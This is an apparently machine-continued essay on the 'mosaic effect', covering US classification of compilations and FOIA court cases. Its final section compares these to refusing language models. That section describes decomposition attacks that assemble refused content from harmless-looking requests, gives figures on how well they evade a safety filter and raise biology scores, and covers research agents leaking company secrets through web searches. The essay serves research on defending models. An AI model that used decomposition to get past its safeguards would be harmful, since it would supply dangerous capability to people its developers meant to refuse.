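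In *Classification of Compilations of Information*, a version of which appeared as an article in 1992, the classification specialist Arvin Quist describes guides for communications security. They treated individual inventory reports of certain equipment as unclassified, but a "substantially complete" list of the equipment at one site as classified. Quist asks whether "substantially complete" means 75 percent of the equipment, or 85, 95 or 99. He also cites a hypothetical case in which the location of one missile silo is unclassified and the locations of all 500 are classified. An employee whose guide covers only those two cases can't tell from it whether the locations of 23 silos, or of 499, are classified.

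A vague entry also leaves employees to define the secret, which only an official with original classification authority may do. For example, an employee may have to decide whether 85 percent is "substantially complete."

Departments have also disagreed about whether to classify compilations at all. The Atomic Energy Commission told its staff in 1958 that "a compilation of unclassified information is unclassified." Guides from its successor, the Department of Energy, state that classified nuclear information "must not be so subdivided" that every part is unclassified. The Defense Department's 1982 security regulation said that compilations should normally stay unclassified, except in unusual cases where the combination provides "an added factor".

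The commission explained in 1959 that one shipping record might show only a trivial quantity of material, while many records together could reveal an important total. Under its approach, officials therefore had to classify enough of the individual records that no one could work out the total from the rest. A statistical agency similarly hides harmless counts in a table to protect a sensitive one. Under the Defense Department's exception, officials could instead leave every record unclassified and classify only the full set.

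### Marking a compiled document

The markings on a classified compilation can look contradictory. In the file on the army unit, each memo would be marked (U) for unclassified, while the whole file would be marked Secret. The regulation therefore requires clear instructions on when the parts form a classified compilation and when they don't. Under these instructions, either memo could circulate separately, but the date and the country must not appear together.

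Officials don't have to write down the expected damage when they classify something, but they must be able to do so if someone later challenges the decision.

Electronic documents are harder to mark because their contents can change with each request. If a database can't determine the right marking for a query's result, the regulation's default is to mark it at the highest level of anything in the database and add a warning that some of the contents may be less sensitive. Officials mark each classified web page according to its own contents, regardless of the pages it links to, so the marking need not reflect what a reader could learn by following the links.

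### Should officials classify the list or one of its entries?

Quist argued that officials should not classify a compilation unless the compiler has added something of substance. If the separate facts are open, an adversary can gather them too, so the government pays to protect a secret it can't keep. Employees may also lose respect for classification when they see it used this way. If a compilation does reveal a secret, Quist thought the likely cause was a mistake in the classification guide, which should have classified at least one of the items. He compared this to cutting a secret photograph into a jigsaw puzzle and holding back a key piece.

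A committee of one former assistant secretary of defense and four retired senior officers had objected before him. In 1956 it cited the classification of compilations as an example of the Defense Department's "attempt to do the impossible".

One of Quist's arguments fails, however, because items that are harmless separately can do harm together, as the two payroll totals that exposed Dodd's salary did. He reasons that releasing one unclassified item causes no damage, so releasing any number of them causes none either, because zeros add up to zero.

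His alternative also has a drawback, because people have to use the individual entries and everyone who handles a classified one needs a security clearance, as with the fuel figures for secret flights. Leaving the entries open and classifying only the list lets people work, but it protects the secret only until an outsider collects the entries.

Quist did accept that officials may classify a compilation if the compiler adds information that is secret or becomes secret in combination with the rest. An expert who picks out the reliable measurements from a mass of published ones adds such information, because the selection shows which figures to trust, but a clerk who alphabetizes a list of addresses does not. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guidance made a similar exception, since the fact that a list is complete or represents an official evaluation may be classified. This answers part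 of Quist's objection. An adversary who has pieced together 480 silo locations from scattered documents can't be sure whether they are all correct or how many are missing, and an official list would settle both questions.

He also considered classifying any compilation that took great effort to produce, since an adversary would then have to spend the same effort. He rejected the idea, partly because copyright and trade secret law generally don't reward such labour. The comparison is weak because secrecy, unlike copyright, is often meant to slow down an enemy.

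Similar problems arise with items that are already classified. Quist suggested that 100 different Confidential items might together do as much damage as one Secret item. In principle, he would classify such a collection as Secret, but he saw that this would be hard to administer. An employee cleared only for Confidential material could read one report with 60 items and another with 50, and would then have read a Secret collection without opening a Secret document.

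### The *Progressive* case

The executive order covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls, so it doesn't apply to a private author who compiles facts from a public library. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which the order leaves in force, has no such limit. It restricts data about the design of atomic weapons, and it allows the government to ask a court to stop someone from revealing those data.

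In March 1979 the government used that power against *The Progressive*, a Wisconsin magazine that planned to publish an article about the hydrogen bomb by Howard Morland, a freelance writer. Morland had no security clearance and said he had relied on public sources and interviews. The government replied that the article contained restricted data, regardless of where he had found it. It also argued that public information could become restricted once someone had compiled it.

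Judge Robert Warren granted a preliminary injunction against publication. He found that the article contained important ideas that were not public, so his decision didn't depend on the argument about compiling public facts. But he noted that an author needs expertise to recognise which information is relevant and make sense of it. On Quist's account, this expertise separates a list from a compilation that may contain something new.

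The government dropped the case that September, after a Madison newspaper printed another private researcher's letter containing similar information. *The Progressive* published Morland's article in its November issue. No appeals court ruled on whether the government may restrict a compilation made entirely from public sources.

### The 2013 open-data policy

In May 2013 the Office of Management and Budget, which supervises federal agencies for the president, told them to publish more of their data in forms that computers can read. Its memorandum, *Open Data Policy*, also warned that the mosaic effect could identify people or threaten security.

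Before releasing potentially sensitive data, agencies had to consider what else was public, in any medium and from any source, and decide whether some combination would create such a risk. Their decision could affect how much they released and in how much detail. This task was much wider than applying section 1.7(e), which concerns a particular compilation. The memorandum also covered risks to personal privacy, and it gave agencies no new power to classify. Congress wrote a similar concern about combined data into the OPEN Government Data Act, which became law in January 2019.

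No agency can carry out such an assessment in full. One with 1,000 datasets has 499,500 possible pairs and more than 166 million possible groups of three, even before counting anything published elsewhere. Quist set an equally demanding standard for guides. He wanted officials to assume that every reader is an expert who knows all the related unclassified information.

In practice, officials consider the combinations they can think of and correct the guides later. The regulation encourages employees to report entries that need to change, and it requires agencies to review their guides at least every five years, but new information can appear at any time between reviews.

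### Facts that are already public

If an official notices a dangerous combination too late, the agency may be unable to undo the release. The regulation allows an agency to reclassify information it has properly declassified and released only if it can contact most of the people who have it and prevent wider circulation. For material on the internet, the agency must consider how often people have viewed it and whether anyone has copied or publicised it, so it is unlikely to be able to reclassify a widely read page. The agency can still classify its own compilation, but anyone who has saved the pages can compile them again.

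### Over-classification and officials' replies

A rule about what facts might reveal together is easy to apply too broadly, because almost any document could be useful to someone who has the right documents to combine it with. Lauren Harper, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that most classification decisions are subjective and that "damage to the national security" is too vague a standard. She notes that the State Department may approve a document for release and the Central Intelligence Agency may then insist that it stay secret. Harper wants Congress to define the standard in law and to penalise agencies that habitually classify too much.

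Officials reply that wrongly disclosing information is worse than wrongly withholding it. Schroeder defended the 1982 rule on doubtful cases by pointing out that a wrongful disclosure cannot be undone, whereas a wrongful delay would be short. That is a good argument for a 30-day pause, but not for a classification that may last up to 25 years.

They can also point to the procedure for challenges. Employees with access to a compilation can question its classification in writing without giving detailed reasons, and agencies can't punish them for a good-faith challenge. The agency has 60 days to give an initial response, and the employee can appeal to an interagency panel. But the people most likely to know that the facts are already public may work outside the government. They can request a declassification review or sue for the records, but they have to argue about a document they haven't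 seen.

The Defense Department is now trying to automate some of this work. In a memo, the department blamed outdated procedures for "dysfunction" that endangers its mission, Lawrence and Vincent (2026) report in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*. The following month, a federal advisory board discussed an Air Force system for automated classification (*PIDB Executive Session Held on November 10, 2026*). Software can compare a draft with far more documents than a human reviewer could read. But someone still has to decide which combinations are secret, and an official has to define a phrase like "substantially complete" before a program can apply it consistently.

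## How do American courts judge the claim that a harmless document completes a mosaic?

Classification by compilation protects a collection the government has assembled itself. A mosaic claim concerns a single document, and the other pieces may be anywhere. If the requester sues for the document, a judge has to decide whether releasing it would be dangerous. Judges have usually accepted the agency's judgment, often without learning what the other pieces are.

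### The agency's burden and the judge's deference

As written, the Freedom of Information Act favours the requester. Schulhofer explains in *Access to National Security Information Under the US Freedom of Information Act* that the agency has to prove that an exemption applies and release whatever it can separate from the secret parts of a record. It also has to file a log, called a Vaughn index, with a specific reason for each item it withholds. The judge decides the matter afresh and may read the disputed document in private.

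The agency's evidence usually consists of affidavits, which are sworn statements by its officials. Congress was ambivalent about how much judges should trust them. In 1973 the Supreme Court ruled that judges could not review a decision to classify. Congress overturned that rule the next year over President Ford's veto, and ignored his proposal that judges uphold any classification with a reasonable basis. But the committee that settled the final text expected judges to give an agency's affidavit "substantial weight".

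Schulhofer argues that most judges now apply the test that Ford proposed. Under one common standard, the agency wins if its affidavit places the material logically within the exemption, nothing in the record contradicts the affidavit, and there is no sign of bad faith. A requester who hasn't read the document can rarely contradict the affidavit, and outside experts don't help much. The Department of Justice's *FOIA Guide, 2004 Edition* (2004) reports that judges have rejected the opinions of people including a retired admiral, a former CIA agent and a former ambassador who had personally prepared some of the records.

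The exchange of affidavits can last for years. In one lawsuit, the FBI filed two declarations in 2022 and later added another (Napier, 2026), partly to address points the judge had raised in January 2024.

Judges also disregard who is asking. The Justice Department's guide describes a government employee with a Top Secret clearance who could not get classified records about himself, because the exemption depends on the material, not the requester. Once an agency gives a document to one person, it can't stop that person from publishing it, so in effect it has released the document to everyone. Keeping a separate history for each requester, as a query auditor might, would therefore give an agency little protection.

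### How the mosaic entered the case law

The reasoning began in *United States v. Marchetti* (1972). Victor Marchetti, a former CIA officer who had signed a secrecy agreement, planned to write a book about the agency, and the CIA asked a court to make him submit his work for review first. He argued that this violated his freedom of speech. A federal appeals court upheld the review but allowed the CIA to block only classified information that it had not officially disclosed. The judges declined to check whether the CIA had classified any particular item correctly, because "what may seem trivial to the uninformed" could matter a great deal to someone with a broader view. They thought judges were poorly suited to look for dangerous combinations of information, and they did not identify one in Marchetti's work.

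In *Halkin v. Helms* (1978), opponents of the Vietnam War sued over the National Security Agency's interception of their international messages. The government invoked the state secrets privilege, which lets it keep sensitive evidence out of a lawsuit, and refused to confirm whose messages it had collected. The trial judge let part of the case proceed because congressional inquiries had already revealed so much about one of the programmes. The appeals court for the District of Columbia (the D.C. Circuit) disagreed, reasoning that if the agency confirmed this, a foreign intelligence service could work out which channels it was monitoring. The judges compared modern intelligence work to constructing a mosaic. Their decision left the plaintiffs unable to prove that anyone had intercepted their messages.

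Two years later the same court applied this reasoning to a FOIA request for the amounts the CIA had paid in legal fees. According to Schulhofer, the judges in *Halperin v. CIA* acknowledged that there was no apparent way the figures could endanger national security. They still let the CIA withhold the figures, because a fee might help identify a covert transaction "when combined with other small leads". The judges accepted the mere possibility of a deduction, whereas in *Halkin* they had explained what an adversary could deduce and how.

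The Supreme Court endorsed the argument in *CIA v. Sims* (1985). The requesters wanted the names of the researchers and institutions involved in a CIA programme of behaviour-modification research. The CIA relied on a law that protects intelligence sources and methods. The Court held that the researchers were intelligence sources and that the CIA could also withhold the names of institutions, since an observer might use a university's name to identify a researcher. The CIA had already named many of the institutions, but the justices did not think this weakened its case, because a government may release some information to send a message. They wrote that the CIA director's decisions deserved "great deference" because he knew "the whole picture" and judges did not.

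This makes a mosaic claim very hard to defeat, because judges who accept that they can't see all the related information have no basis for finding that a particular document would be harmless when combined with it.

### The detainees of September 11

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the government detained people across the country and had counted 1,182 by early November. It held more than 700 on immigration charges. Civil liberties groups had read reports of mistreatment and requested the names of the detainees and their lawyers, and the dates and places of arrest, detention and release.

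The government relied mainly on Exemption 7(A), which covers law enforcement records whose release "could reasonably be expected to interfere" with enforcement proceedings. It did not claim that this information was classified. The trial judge ordered the names released. She held that the mosaic theory applied only to classified information under Exemption 1, and that for other records the government had to assess each disclosure individually.

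Sentelle (2003) wrote the D.C. Circuit's two-to-one decision in *Center for National Security Studies v. U.S. Department of Justice*, which reversed that order. He reasoned that a terrorist group, knowing roughly where its members were in September 2001, could use a complete list of detainees to see which members and places the investigators had reached and which they had missed. It could also use the list to intimidate witnesses. The group might already know about some of the arrests, but an official list would confirm its guesses. Asking for every name weakened the requesters' case, because a complete list would reveal more than a few names would.

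Sentelle also held that deference depends on the danger to national security, not on which exemption an agency uses. This removed an important safeguard, because Exemption 7(A), unlike Exemption 1, covers unclassified information. Ashcroft (2003), in *Statement of Attorney General John Ashcroft*, welcomed the decision for denying terrorists "a virtual roadmap" to the investigation.

Judge David Tatel dissented. He accepted that the government might have good reasons for withholding some of the information, but argued that it had to show which information that was. Its own affidavit conceded that some detainees had no useful information, and he asked what a terrorist group could learn from the names of people it had never heard of. The detainees were also only some of the people investigators had questioned, so the list might mislead. If the government had detained two people in Detroit and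 questioned a thousand in Chicago, a reader of the list would wrongly conclude that the investigation was focused on Detroit.

Tatel also objected that the government had treated every item alike. Its affidavit described the danger of releasing names together with the places and dates of arrest, but didn't address whether the dates alone would be safe. It gave no reason for withholding release dates, although someone who had both the arrest and release dates could work out how long the government had held each person. In effect, Tatel wanted the government to check the possible combinations and release the safe ones.

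The majority replied that even an innocent detainee might have known one of the hijackers or attended the same mosque, in which case his name could reveal where investigators had been looking. The inference is plausible, but the evidence for it was a newspaper article about one man. Tatel thought officials should have to state such facts under oath, privately if necessary. He also noted that the government had itself publicly named several detainees. Its lawyers said it had strategic reasons, but no official had sworn to them. In *Sims*, by contrast, the CIA director had explained his reasons in an affidavit.

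### Where judges have set limits

Judges disagreed more openly about whether the government could close immigration hearings for detainees it considered to be of special interest. The government defended the closures with an affidavit by Dale Watson, an FBI counterterrorism official, who warned that terrorists could piece together information revealed in court. A federal appeals court in Philadelphia upheld the closures in *North Jersey Media Group v. Ashcroft* (2002), though it admitted that Watson's statements were "to some degree speculative". According to Just Security, the judges thought terrorists might learn even from what the government left out, which could show what investigators had not yet discovered.

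The appeals court in Cincinnati had ruled the other way a few weeks earlier, in *Detroit Free Press v. Ashcroft*. It accepted that judges should defer to the government about terrorism but held that closing all such hearings violated the First Amendment. The government could still ask to close a particular hearing. The judges worried that the government could use the mosaic argument to close any public hearing, including a criminal trial.

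A judge later drew the same distinction between a blanket rule and an individual decision in a dispute about the FBI's search slips, which record how the bureau looked for documents in response to earlier FOIA requests. The FBI had a policy of withholding all such slips from the previous 25 years. Withholding only the sensitive slips would show requesters which ones mattered. *Shapiro et al v. Department of Justice*, from the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, recounts that the judge rejected the policy in 2016. Lawfare reported that in 2017 he allowed the FBI to withhold slips that a skilled requester could use to build a mosaic of protected information, as long as it made that argument for each slip.

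Courts rarely refuse outright to defer to an agency. In one of the best-known refusals, *Weatherhead v. United States*, an appeals court ordered the State Department to release a letter from the British government, despite the department's claim that this would harm foreign relations. While the case was before the Supreme Court, the requester revealed that he already had another letter on the same subject, from a British consul. Britain then stopped insisting on confidentiality, and the State Department released the original letter. At the government's request, the Supreme Court nullified the appeals court's ruling, so later requesters could not rely on it. *Weatherhead* was not a mosaic case, but it shows that an agency can badly misjudge what an outsider already has.

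### The FBI's own experiment

The FBI once tested whether requesters could build a mosaic. William Webster, its director, described the test, called Operation Mosaic, in a 1982 article quoted in the complaint by Shapiro (2016) in *Shapiro v. Department of Justice*. FBI staff reexamined records that the bureau had released under FOIA after removing everything it considered sensitive. They found that someone could combine apparently harmless details with records released at another time, or with personal knowledge, to get clues to the identity of an informant or the extent of an investigation. Webster added that the FBI's reviewers had no way of knowing what each requester already knew.

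The test supports the idea behind the mosaic theory, but it can't show how often the danger arises. Webster's account doesn't say how many records the staff examined, how many combinations they tried, or whether they already knew the secrets they were looking for. Clues to an informant's name are much easier to recognise for someone who already knows it. The Census Bureau eventually published the methods and error rates from the test of its own tables, so critics could dispute them. Gradecki (2016) wrote in *Operation Mosaic* that none of the results of the FBI's test had become public. She requested the records, and the FBI replied that it had none.

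Ryan Shapiro, a historian of national security, made similar requests and then sued. He alleges that the FBI ran the test in the 1970s to build support for weakening FOIA. When he asked how the bureau had handled his requests, it gave him a search slip that listed 28 files as responsive or potentially responsive. The FBI said that on closer inspection the files either were irrelevant or had been destroyed.

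A trial judge accepted a mosaic argument from the FBI, according to the Department of Justice's *Shapiro v. DOJ* (2018). The FBI had removed some administrative file numbers because a reader could cross-reference them with public information and learn about an employee's career.

In *Shapiro v. United States Department of Justice* (2019), the D.C. Circuit reversed the ruling on most of the listed files. The FBI had not explained why files first marked as responsive were irrelevant, or how it knew that others no longer existed. For files whose numbers it had blacked out, it hadn't said which explanation applied. Another search had found three files containing the words "Operation Mosaic", and the FBI dismissed them by saying only that they concerned counterintelligence and organised crime. The judges pointed out that Webster had said the mosaic effect was perhaps greatest in those two programmes.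 They sent the case back for better explanations, without ordering the FBI to release anything or deciding whether the mosaic theory was sound.

### Can anyone disprove a mosaic claim?

David Pozen, then a law student at Yale, published the first detailed study of the theory in 2005. Free Government Information's *New paper on "The Mosaic Theory"* reproduces his summary. Pozen considered the theory "essentially valid" as an account of how intelligence analysts work. He objected to its use in court, where agencies had applied it in ways that were untestable, conflicted with FOIA, and invited abuse. He wanted judges to examine mosaic claims more closely.

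To disprove the claim about the CIA's legal fees, for example, a requester would have to show that no foreign service has the other leads or will ever get them. If asked to name those leads, the agency could reply that naming them would complete the mosaic. It can explain privately to the judge, but then the requester can't challenge the explanation.

Schulhofer gives examples of how broadly judges have accepted the mosaic argument. In 2005, one let the CIA withhold its total budget for 1947. An appeals court in Chicago let the agency withhold all the information it had gathered from public sources, because an employee sorting out the harmless items might miss a clue that a foreign intelligence service would catch. By that reasoning, an agency can withhold a document even if its own experts see no danger in releasing it.

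Public information can also strengthen an agency's mosaic argument, yet it rarely helps the requester. The more that is already public, the more pieces an adversary can combine with a new document. One judge upheld the secrecy of CIA budget figures partly because, combined with information already available, they would reveal too much about trends. The Justice Department's guide cites a ruling that 180,000 pages of CIA records about Guatemala could stay secret despite extensive public reporting on the CIA's involvement in the 1954 coup there. An earlier disclosure counts against the agency only if it was official, as specific as the information requested, and an exact match for it. The reason for this rule is that official confirmation removes an adversary's doubts.

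Jaffer (2010), in *The Mosaic Theory*, separates the theory as a description from its use as an argument. Hardly anyone disputes that small facts can become significant in combination, but the government's use of this idea to justify withholding records, silencing people, or collecting information about them is controversial. The description alone doesn't settle these disputes, because almost any fact could be part of some mosaic. A judge still has to decide how likely the harm is and how much the public would lose through secrecy.

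People have also used mosaic reasoning against the government. In *United States v. Jones* (2012), the police tracked a suspect's car by satellite for nearly a month. The D.C. Circuit held that the tracking was a search under the Fourth Amendment because the whole record gave a full picture of the man's life, even though each trip revealed little. The Supreme Court agreed that it was a search, but the majority relied on the fact that the police had physically attached the device to the car. Justices Alito and Sotomayor supported some version of the mosaic approach in separate opinions. The legal scholar Orin Kerr asks how a judge could tell when there are enough observations to make a mosaic. Officials have a similar difficulty in saying how many entries make a list secret.

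One can defend deference to agencies without believing that every mosaic argument is right. In *Is There Still a "Sound Legal Basis"?*, written after the detainee decision, Anderson argues that law enforcement agencies know more than judges about terrorist threats and that judges should generally accept the agencies' decisions on homeland security. But he would still require an agency to separate out the information it can release and give at least a minimal explanation for withholding the rest.

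Schulhofer replies that officials have expertise but also bureaucratic reasons to prefer secrecy. A judge can call on experts when needed, and is better placed than an intelligence agency to assess the value of openness. This argument doesn't help much when only the agency knows which pieces an adversary has, but it does support asking the agency to describe the inference it fears. The judges in *Halkin* were able to describe such an inference in a published opinion.

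### Does a better explanation change the result?

Perlin (2020), in *Defense and Deference*, tested whether the quality of an agency's explanation affects the outcome of Exemption 1 cases. Earlier researchers had looked for other predictors, such as whether a judge read the documents in private. Perlin assessed whether the government's declarations were adequate and modelled the effect on the outcome. Judges upheld the government's claims 76.2 percent of the time even when its submissions were substandard, and the quality of the declarations made no statistically significant difference.

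The result is consistent with Schulhofer's complaint about deference, but it doesn't show that 76.2 percent of those decisions were wrong. The government may explain a real secret badly, and a statistical test can miss a modest effect. Perlin also studied Exemption 1 claims in general, not mosaic claims specifically. She thinks the main problem is how judges reach their decisions, not how often the government wins.

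In one of her examples, closer scrutiny led the Defense Department to release documents it had withheld. The *Washington Post* requested records in 1981 about the failed attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran, and the dispute grew to 2,000 documents. Seven years into the lawsuit, a court-appointed expert reviewed a sample and questioned some of the withholdings. The department looked again and released many documents, including the text of an Associated Press news report. It had not identified that document as a news report in its submissions to the judge.

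Perlin proposes requiring agencies to state the probability that a disclosure would cause damage. For a mosaic claim, an official would have to estimate the probability of each step leading to that damage. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that an adversary has the other pieces, a 50 percent chance that it would then see how they fit, and an 80 percent chance that it couldn't learn the secret some other way. If each figure takes the earlier steps into account, the chance that releasing the document would give the secret away is 4 percent. Officials could seldom justify such exact figures, and they would have an incentive to choose high ones. But a judge could at least ask about each step, and an official who couldn't say what the other pieces were would have trouble giving the first figure.

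## How far does a refusing language model resemble a guarded database?

A refusing language model closely resembles a guarded database when it has to protect a specific fact, such as a figure in a company's files. The resemblance is much weaker when a developer wants to withhold a dangerous capability, because nobody can list everything the capability consists of or calculate when a set of answers has supplied it.

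*LLM Censorship* (2023), an early statement of the problem, described "Mosaic Prompts", in which a user gets permitted pieces of text from a model and assembles them into text the model would refuse to write. The paper argued that no filter on a model's output can prevent this in the worst case without severe limits on what users may ask. A partitioned database is safe because of a similar limit, since it answers queries only about fixed blocks of records.

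### Matching the parts

| Guarded database | Refusing language model |
|---|---|
| Confidential record | Harmful capability |
| Query | Request |
| Permitted answer | Answer to a harmless-looking request |
| Limit on the size of a query set | Filter that judges one request at a time |

A database query closely resembles a request to a language model, since in both cases the system has no access to the user's reasons for asking. The answers are also similar, since a payroll total and a correct explanation of some ordinary chemistry are both harmless alone and useful to honest people.

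A filter that reads one request at a time has the same weakness as a size rule. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, tested Llama Guard, a model that classifies requests as safe or unsafe. They used decomposition to turn two kinds of question into smaller requests: questions that leading models refuse and questions that they answer. Given one request of each kind, the filter rated the one from a refused question as more suspicious 60 percent of the time, when guessing would give 50 percent. For jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a model into answering a forbidden question directly, the figure was 71 percent. Training the filter on examples of the same attacks raised the figures to 76 percent for decomposition and 89 percent for jailbreaks.

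These measurements cover only one filter, though, and another might do better. Denning and colleagues proved something much stronger, that trackers defeat size rules in almost any useful database.

A refusing language model most closely resembles a guarded database when it has access to a confidential record, and less so when its refusals are meant to withhold a harmful capability.

### A research agent that leaks company facts

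*MosaicLeaks* (Gurung, Gella and colleagues, 2026) stud ​ied research agents, programs that use a language model to answer questions by searching a company's private documents and the web. The documents stay inside the company, but the web searches go to an outside service. The researchers assumed that an observer there sees every search an agent makes for one task, in order, and nothing else.

In one example, an agent wants to know how much online traffic grew at a company called Lee's Market in 2020. Its first two web searches are about that growth. It finds the figure, 15 percent, in a private file and uses it in a third web search on another question. No single search states that traffic at Lee's Market grew by 15 percent, but an observer who sees all three can guess that the figure in the third is the growth the agent was looking for in the first two.

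Here the researchers could list the secrets. They had a language model extract 3,686 private questions and answers from the companies' documents, and checked whether the observer, also a language model, could work out any of the answers. They counted a leak if the observer got at least part of one answer right. The table shows the results for a small model, Qwen3-4B, on tasks about a company absent from its training tasks.

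| Extra training | Tasks solved | Tasks with a leak |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.7% | 34.0% |
| For accuracy only | 59.3% | 51.8% |
| For accuracy and privacy | 58.1% | 6.5% |

Training for accuracy alone made leaks more common, partly because the agent made more searches. Instructing the untrained model to avoid leaks reduced them only to 25.5 percent. Privacy training worked mainly by making the searches vaguer, which is a form of coarsening applied to the questions instead of the answers. The share of searches that named the company fell from 42.9 to 16.8 percent, and the share that contained a percentage fell from 17.3 to 5.3 percent.

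The privacy training penalised each batch of searches for what it revealed alone and for what it added to earlier batches. When Gurung and colleagues used only the first penalty, 15.1 percent of tasks still leaked, more than twice the share under the full training. Taking the history into account helped, as it does with database queries.

The percentages are better for comparing the three versions than for predicting leaks in practice. A real observer might see only some of the searches, or see them mixed with other people's. The documents came from three invented companies, and no human checked the judgments about leaks. When a different language model acted as observer and judge on a sample of 100 tasks, it found leaks in 14.3 percent after privacy training, compared with the original judge's 7.3 percent, but both judges ranked the three versions in the same order.

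A model's ordinary replies can also give away a specific secret. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) showed that an outsider can often infer a secret number from a model's answers to unrelated requests, even though the model refuses to reveal it.

### Why a capability is harder to protect

The owner of a payroll database can list every salary it contains, but a model developer has only broad categories of what to refuse, such as help with biological weapons, and each covers an unlimited number of questions and answers.

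The harmful text may not exist in the model's training data either. In *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) took 100 ordinary how-to instructions, broke them into separate facts, and trained small models on text that contained the facts but not the instructions. The larger of these models gave the missing instructions a higher probability. Removing a dangerous document from the training data may therefore not prevent a model from reproducing its content.

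There is also no exact test for disclosure by a language model. An auditor of sum queries can calculate whether a set of totals determines someone's salary, but a model's answer may contain dozens of statements, some of them wrong, and their usefulness depends on who reads them.

A theorem by Liao and colleagues shows how much harder long answers are to analyse than numbers. It compares the chance that a model's combined answers produce something forbidden with the chance if the answers came from an ideal model that matched the training data perfectly. For k questions, the two chances differ by at most

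√(kΔ/2),

where Δ measures how far the real model's answers are from the ideal ones. As a model improves, Δ shrinks, and its risk must come closer to whatever risk the training data already contain. The theorem doesn't imply that larger models are always more dangerous.

But Δ covers whole answers, so it tends to grow with their length. If each word contributes just 0.01, a 100-word answer has a Δ of 1, and the bound for five questions is about 1.6. Two probabilities can never differ by more than 1, so the theorem gives no useful limit in this case.

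A capability is also more likely than a salary to be available elsewhere. An attacker may be able to find Dodd's salary only in the college's payroll. Much of the information in a language model is also in textbooks, on websites and in other models, so an answer does harm only to the extent that it adds to what the user could already find or do.

Finally, combining a language model's answers takes more skill than subtracting one payroll total from another, which anyone can do. Turning a set of explanations into a working procedure requires knowing what to ask, noticing which answers are wrong, and carrying out the practical work. The same answers could therefore be enough for an expert but useless to a beginner, although the expert may also need them less. Another language model can supply some of the skill a beginner lacks.

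### A bound borrowed from privacy theory

Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, tried to give language models a guarantee like the one that differential privacy gives databases. They begin with a forbidden question and the probability that a user assigns to its correct answer. If the model's replies raise that probability from p to p′, the leakage is

p′ × log(p′/p).

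Multiplying by p′ gives more weight to users who end up nearly certain. Rises from 10 to 90 percent and from 0.1 to 0.9 percent are both ninefold, but with natural logarithms the first counts as a leakage of 1.98 and the second as 0.02. The measure ignores users who become confident of a harmless wrong answer, because a developer has no reason to prevent that.

A service meets the standard if the expected leakage from one reply is at most ε for every request and every starting belief in a specified set. Over k replies, the total is at most kε plus a term for how far the replies depend on each other. That term is zero if the replies are independent once the answer to the forbidden question is fixed. Under differential privacy, the losses add up without this term.

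To meet the standard, Glukhov and colleagues adapted randomised response, a method that protects people who answer sensitive survey questions. The service gives its real answer with probability t and otherwise returns an empty reply. It sets t by dividing ε by the largest expected leakage a single request could cause. If that leakage is 1 and ε is 0.1, the service answers one request in ten. An empty reply reveals nothing because it depends only on chance.

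If empty replies are useless, the service's average usefulness also falls to one-tenth. Even with no extra term for dependence, the service could answer only one request in a hundred if total leakage over ten replies must stay within 0.1.

Glukhov and colleagues also proved a limit on the usefulness of every method that meets the standard. If knowing the answer to a forbidden question would also settle an honest user's question, that user can learn at most ε, plus whatever the reply reveals about harmless answers to the forbidden question. The limit is looser when the honest question is about something else, so it would most restrict people such as virologists, whose ordinary work overlaps with what a developer wants to withhold.

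In practice, nobody can calculate the largest possible leakage for a general-purpose model, because that would require knowing how every possible reply would change the beliefs of every kind of user. Glukhov and colleagues used multiple-choice questions in their experiments, for which a user's beliefs can be written as a few probabilities.

### Can noise work when the user needs a correct answer?

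Adding noise works for statistics because a small error hardly matters in a figure about a large group. But a user who asks a model how to repair a program or what dose of a medicine is safe needs that one answer to be right.

Randomised response avoids false answers by sometimes giving none, but a user who gets an empty reply can ask again. If the service answers one request in ten, 22 attempts give a 90 percent chance of getting the real answer. Every attempt counts towards the bound on total leakage, so the provider would have to limit attempts, including those by honest users. It could instead store its choice for each question and repeat it, but users could get around that by rewording the question, as they could with Denning's random samples.

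The bound also limits only the average leakage. An expected leakage of 0.1 could mean that one user in ten gets a complete answer and the others get nothing. That would still be dangerous if the answer could help someone kill many people.

Users can get around deliberate mistakes by testing a program, looking up a fact, or asking several times and keeping the parts of the answer that stay the same. The mistakes would mostly mislead people who can't check the answers, including honest users.

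### Do combined answers really help?

Glukhov and colleagues found that decomposition helped a small model answer biology questions that a safety filter had flagged, and that it leaked about twice as much information as a jailbreak. Brown and colleagues object that the questions came from a collection that leading models rarely refuse to answer. Two Claude models answered more than 99.9 percent of its questions directly. When a model will answer a question directly, decomposition gives worse results than asking it.

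Brown and colleagues therefore had a language model write new biology questions. They kept a question only if a safety-trained model refused it, smaller open models usually got it wrong, and several strong models agreed on the answer. Only about 1 percent met all three conditions, which left 50 multiple-choice questions. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, then tried to answer these using a stronger model's replies to harmless-looking requests. The table shows the share of correct answers for four stronger models available in 2025.

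| Stronger model | Asked directly | Decomposition |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 50.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.0% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 68.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.0% | 74.0% |

The direct scores are low largely because the models refused, so comparing against them exaggerates the benefit of decomposition. A better baseline is the small model working alone, which got 28 to 33 percent of the questions right when it answered the harmless-looking requests itself. Using GPT-5's answers instead raised the score by about 20 percentage points, even though GPT-5 answered fewer than half of the requests.

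The benefit also depends on which model the user already has. Qwen3-235B, a much stronger open model, got 73 percent right both alone and with GPT-5's help, but gained 12 points with help from Gemini 2.5. Llama-3.1-405B rose from 34 to 71 percent with GPT-5, though its unaided score was low partly because it refused some of the questions.

These results are good evidence that combining answers can add to someone's knowledge, but not that it lets them carry out a harmful plan. Answering a multiple-choice question is much easier than doing laboratory work. The answer key also came from agreement between models instead of from experts, so a mistake the models shared would count as correct.

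The August 2026 study by Liao and colleagues was larger and used written results instead of multiple choice. It covered 600 harmful goals in 12 subject areas. Eight models each received five neutral-looking questions per goal, and another model combined each set of answers. The eight models answered about 90 percent of the questions without any refusal, partly refused 7 percent and fully refused 3 percent. GPT-5.2 partly refused 19 percent, but a partial refusal could still contain useful information.

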